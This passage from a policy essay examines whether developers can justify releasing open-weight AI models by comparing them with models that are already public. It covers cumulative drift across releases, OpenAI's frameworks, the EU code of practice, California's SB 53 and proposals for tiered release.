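| 2 | 48% | 4 points | 8 points |
| 3 | 52% | 4 points | 12 points |
| 4 | 56% | 4 points | 16 points |
| 5 | 60% | 4 points | 20 points |

All five releases pass the relative test, and the fifth reaches the danger level. If the developers had kept comparing each release with the original 40%, the second release would have failed.

In general, if the best public score starts at b and each release adds d points, the score after n releases is

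b + n × d.

The relative test limits how much each release can add (d), but not the number of releases (n). A stricter margin therefore only slows the total increase. If each release adds two points instead of four, it takes ten releases instead of five to reach 60%.

Epoch's index shows a similar climb. Qwen3 Thinking scores 145.8 points, DeepSeek V3.2 146.5, Kimi K2.5 148.2, GLM-5.1 149.9 and Kimi K2.6 151.6. Each later model is less than two points above the one before, which is well within the uncertainty of the scores. But the gaps add up to 5.8 points in nine months, or about 70% of the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A series of near-ties can therefore amount to a real advance, although the index measures general ability and so doesn't show that danger rose by the same proportion.

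Small tests make this worse because a four-point lead on one would nearly always be "within noise". Developers could then wrongly report a tie at every step.

Some advances are large enough for the relative test to detect. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 by about eight points on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.3 beat Kimi K3 by a similar amount on ExploitGym with a two-hour limit. A relative test with a five-point margin would have flagged both. The test is useful for detecting sudden jumps, but it can't be the only test.

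### The moving-target objection

Özcan and colleagues accept that OpenAI's approach to gpt-oss "may seem sensible", but object that it relied on a baseline that keeps changing, followed the company's internal framework and had no external oversight. They note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations.

The objection is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because its formal case for release was absolute and didn't depend on rivals' models. OpenAI also consulted outside reviewers, though they had no power to stop the release.

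It is a good objection to the relative claim, though. The baseline rises whenever anyone publishes a better model, tested or not, and a careful developer can't control that. If OpenAI had repeated its comparison a few months later, it would have had to include the new models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the same margin would have allowed a more capable release.

Özcan and colleagues would instead base release conditions on a model's capabilities, with stricter conditions for more advanced models. Developers might share the weights of some future models only with verified users. The conditions would stay the same when a rival published a stronger model. But setting the capability levels is hard when testers can't agree whether a model is two months or eight months behind the frontier.

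### Can refusing to release achieve anything?

Refusing to publish a model can't withdraw a capability that is already public, and a developer who ignores this may give up the benefits of a release without preventing any harm.

The reply justifies a particular release only if three things are true:

- The public model is at least as good at the harmful task, after testers have put equal effort into both models.
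- The people likely to misuse the new model could get and run the old one.
- The new model doesn't make the task much cheaper or easier.

The second condition can fail even for a leading model. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many Hugging Face downloads as gpt-oss had at the same age, according to CAISI. Anyone could have downloaded it, but assuming that attackers already use it would probably overstate the baseline.

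Price can also matter. AISI estimated that a long attempt at one of its simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model made less progress than the other two. But if two models were equally capable and one cost much less to run, it could add risk by letting attackers make far more attempts.

The reply also covers only the capability that is already public. In the example, the developer of the second model can say that people would still have the 44% if it withheld the model, but this doesn't justify adding the extra four points, which nobody has until the developer publishes the model.

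The argument is much weaker as a defence of a policy of repeated releases than of a single release. Each of the five developers can truthfully say that its model changed little, but together they raised the public baseline from 40% to 60%. If one company had made all five releases, it would have justified the later ones by citing a baseline it had raised itself. A company that plans to keep publishing models should therefore consider the combined effect of its releases.

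The hardest case is when a public model has already passed the danger level. Withholding an equally capable model then does the least good, so the argument for release is strongest when public models are most dangerous. Withholding could still help if the new model would be easier to run or would help other developers train a stronger one. Otherwise, better defences are likely to prevent more harm than one company withholding its model.

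### Three ways to stop the drift

A developer could add an absolute ceiling to the relative test, compare every model with a baseline fixed at a stated date, or limit the total change over several releases. The table applies these rules to the example, with the same five-point margin for the fixed baseline and a ten-point limit on the total change.

| Rule | First release it stops | Limit on the public score |
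|---|---|---|
| Relative test alone | None | None |
| Relative test and a ceiling of 60% | 5 | Below 60% |
| Baseline fixed at 40% | 2 | 45% |
| No more than 10 points in total | 3 | 50% |

**An absolute ceiling** is the remedy OpenAI's paper points towards, and the only one of the three that depends directly on how dangerous the model is. But developers need to know roughly where the danger begins, and they should stop short of that point because a model that scores 56% on a noisy test might really be at 60%.

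The ceiling doesn't restrict a developer whose models are well below it. Once its models reach the ceiling, the developer can't publish the weights of its best ones, while rivals who ignore the rule can. It would lose users who need to run or modify a model themselves, and its influence over the tools that people build around open models. It could still keep part of the market by selling access to a closed version with filters and monitoring.

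**A fixed baseline** is easier to apply. Testers can keep the weights of an open model and rerun it years later on better tests, whereas a company may withdraw a closed one. But a fixed baseline with a margin sets a fixed ceiling. If the baseline score is 40% and the margin is five points, no new model may exceed 45%, however far that is from the danger level. The comparison also stops measuring marginal risk, because it ignores what people have gained since the chosen date.

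This rule would disadvantage a developer that followed it alone more than the other rules would. If the developer had fixed its baseline at the best open model of August 2025 and allowed a small margin, it might have been unable to release a model as capable as Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. Holding back would have done little for safety if models that capable were harmless, or if rivals had already passed that level.

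A limit on cumulative change only works if it counts everyone's releases. If each company counts only its own, five companies can still add four points each. But under a shared limit, rivals can use up the allowance and leave a cautious developer unable to release its model, which would encourage companies to release before others do. Someone would also have to track the total. A limit that resets every year would only slow the rise, though that would give defenders more time to prepare.

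A cumulative limit works better as a trigger for new tests. Once public models had gained ten points since the last full assessment of absolute danger, developers would have to repeat it before publishing anything stronger. This would take time and money, but developers wouldn't have to give up the open-weight market to their rivals. In the example, the new assessment would come at the third release, while models are still some way below the danger level.

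Developers should still use a moving baseline to estimate what a release adds, because only a comparison with current models can show that. But the decision to publish should also depend on a ceiling that does not rise when a rival publishes a stronger model.

### Will rivals ignore the limits?

How much a developer loses by showing restraint depends on what other developers do, and some of them have become more cautious. In November 2026, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their newest models before releasing them. Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. China's Ministry of Commerce had proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure.

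These decisions weaken the assumption that someone else will always publish the next advance. They may not last, since the proposed ban was still a draft. A well-resourced group might also be able to train some of the missing abilities back into an open model. And the decisions don't affect models that are already public. Ding and Anderson cite the security company CrowdStrike, which found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

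A shared standard would spread the burden more evenly. An article in Just Security proposes common tests for all models, open or closed, American or foreign. NIST could issue such a standard but couldn't make it binding. The proposed tests cover problems such as jailbreaks, hidden backdoors and attacks that hijack a model while it works. They would make models more trustworthy for businesses, but they wouldn't stop the dangerous capabilities of public models from rising unless the standard also capped them.

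## Do company frameworks and laws let a developer rely on other developers' models?

Company frameworks and laws let a developer rely on other developers' models only to a limited extent. OpenAI's rules let it relax its safeguards if another company releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but it would be hard for an open-weight model to meet the conditions. The EU's code of practice lets a developer skip outside testing if its model is about as safe as one that already complies. California's law weighs against such reliance, because its definition of catastrophic risk disregards what people can learn from other AI models.

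### OpenAI's dated baselines

OpenAI adopted its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) four months before it released gpt-oss. The framework's High threshold in biology and chemistry depends on how much a model helps novices "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", the year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The baseline therefore excludes today's open-weight models.

Without the fixed 2021 date, rivals could raise OpenAI's threshold by releasing models that add to the existing risk. In the hypothetical case of the 1,000 attackers, the new model leads to 2 more successes than today's open-weight models do, but about 30 more than 2021 tools did. OpenAI has committed to using the larger number for biology, however many models its rivals publish.

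A threshold tied to a past date works much like an absolute ceiling, but its baseline gets harder to reproduce each year. For example, search engines now show AI-written answers, so testers who want a control group with 2021 tools have to block those answers. Hong and colleagues came close to this baseline in their laboratory trial, where the control group could use the internet but not AI.

OpenAI didn't date all of its thresholds.

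| Area | Baseline for a High rating | Could a rival's release move it? |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Tools available in 2021 | No |
| Cybersecurity | "Existing bottlenecks", with no date | Arguably |
| AI self-improvement | What OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024 | No |

OpenAI's wording on cybersecurity lets a developer argue that a new model can't remove a bottleneck if a public model has already removed it by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI probably doesn't intend this, because its examples of removing bottlenecks describe what the model itself can do, such as finding and exploiting important vulnerabilities automatically. But developers will be more tempted to make the argument as open-weight models get better at hacking. OpenAI could rule it out by adding a date, as it did in biology.

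OpenAI also uses a dated baseline to decide which dangers to track. Like Meta, it requires the harm to be "net new", but it compares against existing tools other than frontier AI, such as those available in 2021. In a footnote, OpenAI credits Meta's framework as one influence on its criteria. Meta didn't exclude other companies' models from its own definition until a year later.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. The framework keeps the 2021 baseline for its middle level of biological and chemical risk. In cybersecurity, however, the lowest of its three levels includes models that give help "equivalent to publicly available resources". OpenAI doesn't specify whether those resources include open-weight models. If they do, a new model that matched a dangerous open-weight model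 would fit the lowest level. It could also fit the middle level, which covers models that substantially help small organisations by automating attacks. OpenAI would then have to choose, and the higher level would be safer.

### What happens when a rival releases a dangerous model

The Preparedness Framework has a section headed "Marginal risk". It covers the possibility that another leading developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If that happens, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in the same area of capability. It must first "rigorously confirm" that the situation has arisen, and then meet three conditions:

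- It judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. Critics focused on one sentence in OpenAI's announcement: if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". That sentence is looser than the actual rule, whose conditions the announcement goes on to list. But the critics had a point, because OpenAI alone decides whether it has met those conditions.

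Under the clause, OpenAI may reduce its safeguards for a High model because of a rival's model, but it must still rate its own model High. This is better than the equivalent step in Meta's 2025 framework, where a comparison with existing models could lower the rating, because anyone reading OpenAI's documents would still learn that the model was dangerous.

The condition about overall risk is a marginal-risk test and has the same problems as other such tests. OpenAI would have to estimate how much the release adds to what attackers can already do, and it gives no figure for a "meaningful" increase. Repeating its comparison of gpt-oss with R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 shouldn't satisfy this condition, because the models were prepared unequally and the tests were small.

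OpenAI may also find it hard to confirm what its rivals are doing. In an essay published on 30 November 2026, it acknowledged that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Open-weight models are easier to check because OpenAI can download them, remove their refusals and measure what they can do. With a closed model, OpenAI can see some refusals from outside, but not the rival's monitoring or how quickly the rival bans abusive users.

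### Does the clause prevent a race to the bottom?

OpenAI requires itself to stay more protective than its rival "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". This works if every developer follows the rule, because none may then let its safeguards fall below those of the least protective company, but it works less well if one developer ignores it.

Suppose OpenAI's filters block 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 40%. This condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 45%. If another company then released a model that blocks 10%, OpenAI could drop to 15%. OpenAI would always have to block more than the developer with the weakest safeguards, but that developer's safeguards would determine OpenAI's minimum.

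The overall-risk condition should prevent most of this because, as with Muse Spark, refusals can still stop some people even though a more permissive model exists. If OpenAI applies the condition strictly, it will rarely be able to use the clause for a popular product like ChatGPT.

The framework also lets other companies' models affect decisions in a less conspicuous way. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards on a High model are good enough, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, and the evidence about their safeguards. OpenAI may intend the three conditions to apply here too, but it doesn't attach them to this part of the text. The group could therefore give some weight to a rival's model without anyone announcing that OpenAI had lowered its requirements.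 OpenAI could fix this by disclosing, for every High model, whether the baseline affected the decision.

OpenAI didn't need any of these provisions for gpt-oss, which it had judged to be below High. They may matter more in future, because the clause also applies at the Critical level. In August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to "evolve" the framework. It was still using the framework two weeks later, when it named Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. If a rival released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, OpenAI would have grounds to consider relaxing its own.

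### The EU code: "similarly safe" to what?

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a way to comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues chaired the work on its safety and security chapter, which the European Commission describes as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

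The chapter requires developers to have independent evaluators test their models. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer is exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator or can demonstrate that its model is "similarly safe" to another model already shown to comply with the code. The developer may also be exempt from publishing summaries of its safety framework and its report on the model if the model is "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

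The exemption resembles an argument from marginal risk because it relies partly on comparable benchmark scores. But the developer has to show that the new model is as safe as a reference model whose safety is already known, so a model isn't a suitable reference just because it is public. The exemption also reduces how much a developer has to test and publish, but it doesn't permit the release of a dangerous model.

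A developer considering DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi K2 as the reference could learn a great deal about what either model can do by testing the downloaded weights.

Besides the other model's capabilities, the developer would need to know which dangerous material the original developer filtered from the training data and how it judged the remaining risk, neither of which can be learned from the weights. DeepSeek's technical report on R1 described no tests of what people could do by tampering with the model. A company could carry out the missing safety assessment itself, but this would take at least as much work as having outsiders test its own model, so the exemption would save it no work. On the published evidence, neither R1 nor Kimi K2 would be a convincing reference.

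A developer's own earlier models are much better baselines than other developers' models, because the developer knows how it trained and tested them. OpenAI used o3 this way for gpt-oss, and the EU exemption extends this reasoning from capability to safety. The exemption does not similarly support OpenAI's comparison with R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, because nobody had shown those models to be safe.

Even a well-tested closed model can be a misleading reference for an open-weight one. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology but released it with filters and monitoring. Suppose OpenAI had shown that ChatGPT agent complied with the code because of those safeguards. An open-weight model with identical benchmark scores would be equally capable but much less safe, because users could remove its safeguards. Regulators should accept a closed model as a reference for an open-weight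 one only if the closed model would be acceptable without its safeguards.

Regulators also need to watch for chains of references. If one model qualifies because it is similar to a tested model, and the next qualifies because it is similar to that one, small differences could add up, as they did in the example of the five releases. Requiring every reference model to have gone through the full evaluation would prevent this.

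### California leaves other AI models out of the baseline

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. These risks include a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

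Under *California SB 53* (2025), a risk doesn't count as catastrophic if it comes from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 are foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks, so a developer can't meet this exception by showing that those models already provide the information.

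Under the law's exception, a developer doesn't have to treat a model's ability to repeat a dangerous procedure as a catastrophic risk if a textbook already contains the procedure, but the exception doesn't apply if people can get the procedure only by asking R1. This is close to the baseline in Meta's 2026 framework, which is a world without general-purpose AI. If two companies publish models that explain how to make a weapon, neither can cite the other's model to exclude the risk from the law's definition.

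One difficulty with the exception is that people can publish AI output elsewhere. If someone posts instructions written by R1 on a website, a developer could argue that the website is now the public source. The quoted words don't settle whether the source is the website or R1. As AI-written material spreads on the web, lawyers may have to trace where a piece of information came from, and they will often fail.

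The other difficulty is that the exception covers only information. A dangerous model may also work out why an experiment failed, or carry out a cyberattack by itself, while a textbook can only describe how to exploit a software flaw. Developers shouldn't treat the exception as covering these abilities just because the underlying facts are public.

A developer can't cite R1 to argue that a risk falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't forbid the developer from disclosing the risk and publishing the weights anyway. SB 53 imposes only transparency requirements, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited the release of unreasonably risky models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

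As proposed, New York's RAISE Act would instead have held a developer responsible for harm only if its actions were a "substantial factor" in causing it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. As in the case of the two fires, a developer couldn't have escaped responsibility merely because an attacker could have used another model, but it could have argued about how much its own model contributed.

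### One open-weight release under each text

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that can guide novices through making a known biological weapon. Careful tests show that it is exactly as capable as the best public open-weight model and just as easy to run. The new model is above the developer's own danger threshold, and nobody has shown that the public model is safe. The table applies each text to this case, with OpenAI as the developer in the first two rows.

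| Text | Does the public model change the verdict on danger? | Could the developer publish the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No, the model is High compared with 2021 tools | Only with sufficient safeguards, though OpenAI could lower the requirement if it met its conditions |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | No, the model is at the middle level compared with 2021 tools | Only if safeguards bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level |
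| EU code of practice | No, the public model isn't a suitable reference | The "similarly safe" exemption wouldn't apply, so it would need outside testing and a full assessment |
| California's SB 53 | No, the exception ignores information available only from foundation models | Yes, if it meets the transparency and reporting duties |

The Preparedness Framework is the hardest to apply. Its marginal-risk clause describes almost exactly this situation, since another developer has released a High-capability model without adequate safeguards. The release might also add little to the overall risk, because attackers can already run an equally capable model. OpenAI could meet another condition by announcing that it was lowering its requirements. The remaining condition is that its safeguards must be more protective than the other developer's.

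An open-weight model probably could not meet that condition. OpenAI describes three main kinds of protection against malicious users: training the model to refuse and resist jailbreaks, monitoring how people use it, and giving access only to trusted people. None is reliable once attackers have the weights. If the existing public model also refuses dangerous requests until someone removes the refusals, the two models are equally unprotected.

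OpenAI filtered dangerous material out of the training data for gpt-oss. If it did the same for another model and that model still tested as High, it couldn't count the filtering as a safeguard, because the capability tests would already reflect it. Accepting a higher refusal rate as "more protective" would be a generous reading, and it would ignore the framework's instruction to consider fine-tuning when weights will be released.

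So a strict reading of the clause would almost never permit an open-weight release above the High threshold. The clause is better suited to closed products, where a company can weaken its safeguards and still have stronger ones than a rival.

If the model were dangerous at hacking instead, the developer could argue that the public model had already removed the "existing bottlenecks", so its own model wasn't High and needed no special safeguards. Two models equally far above a danger threshold could get different ratings because OpenAI set a date for one baseline but not the other.

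### Has the reasoning behind gpt-oss become a rule?

Parts of OpenAI's method for assessing gpt-oss were already rules before the model's release. The Preparedness Framework called for testing that matched the access people would have, such as "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning did this thoroughly. The EU code, published less than a month before gpt-oss, recognised comparisons with a model whose safety is known, and OpenAI had used o3 as such a model.

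OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. A "no" is not sufficient for release under any of these frameworks or laws. The marginal-risk clause comes closest, but it applies only when a rival's model has crossed a danger threshold, and equal capability alone does not satisfy it. SB 53 does not allow the comparison for the information it covers.

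None of these frameworks or laws requires developers to assess how far a release advances the public baseline. This omission matters because a model can be a large advance and still stay below the High threshold. A useful rule would require developers to report the size of the advance, while still applying a fixed ceiling to the model itself.

### Proposals for tiered release

Six days before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed in *Beyond the Binary* to replace the choice between open and closed with several levels of access. They argue that a developer should open a model only when there is credible evidence that people can manage the risks. They explicitly reject "precedent" as a reason to do so, along with ideology and commercial pressure.

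Özcan and colleagues also note that one company may consider a model too dangerous to publish while another freely publishes a similar one after minimal evaluation, which would undermine the first company's restraint. They found no commonly adopted standard for when developers should release advanced models openly, and no way to verify whether companies follow their own frameworks.

Tiered release would give the developer of the biological-weapons model options between publishing the weights and keeping them private. The developer could offer the model through an interface with filters, or share the weights with a few vetted hospitals and laboratories that need to run it themselves. This would preserve some of the benefits of openness without giving attackers another copy to download. Unlike Z.AI's two-week delay with GLM-5.3, tiered release wouldn't end with everyone getting the weights.

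Vetting has an obvious weakness. If one recipient leaks the weights or lets somebody steal them, the release becomes public and nobody can reverse it. The more people receive the weights, the more likely this is. If each of 50 recipients has an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%.

Developers should therefore keep the group small, require good security and avoid sharing weights this way if a leak would be catastrophic. Tiered release also helps less when an equally capable model is already public, because attackers can use that one instead. It is most useful for models more capable than any the public can download.

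OpenAI's November 2026 essay proposes shared standards that would address the other weakness, that cautious companies lose business to careless ones. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. The criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

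These thresholds wouldn't rise when a rival published a stronger model, which is a big advantage over a moving baseline. But perplexity is a poor measure of specific dangers. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker if only one developer had filtered hazardous biology from the training data. The proposal would also need a separate rule for open weights. No open-weight model could pass the first threshold if developers have to keep monitoring a model after release, but if monitoring during development is enough, the standard would leave out the main reason publishing weights is risky.
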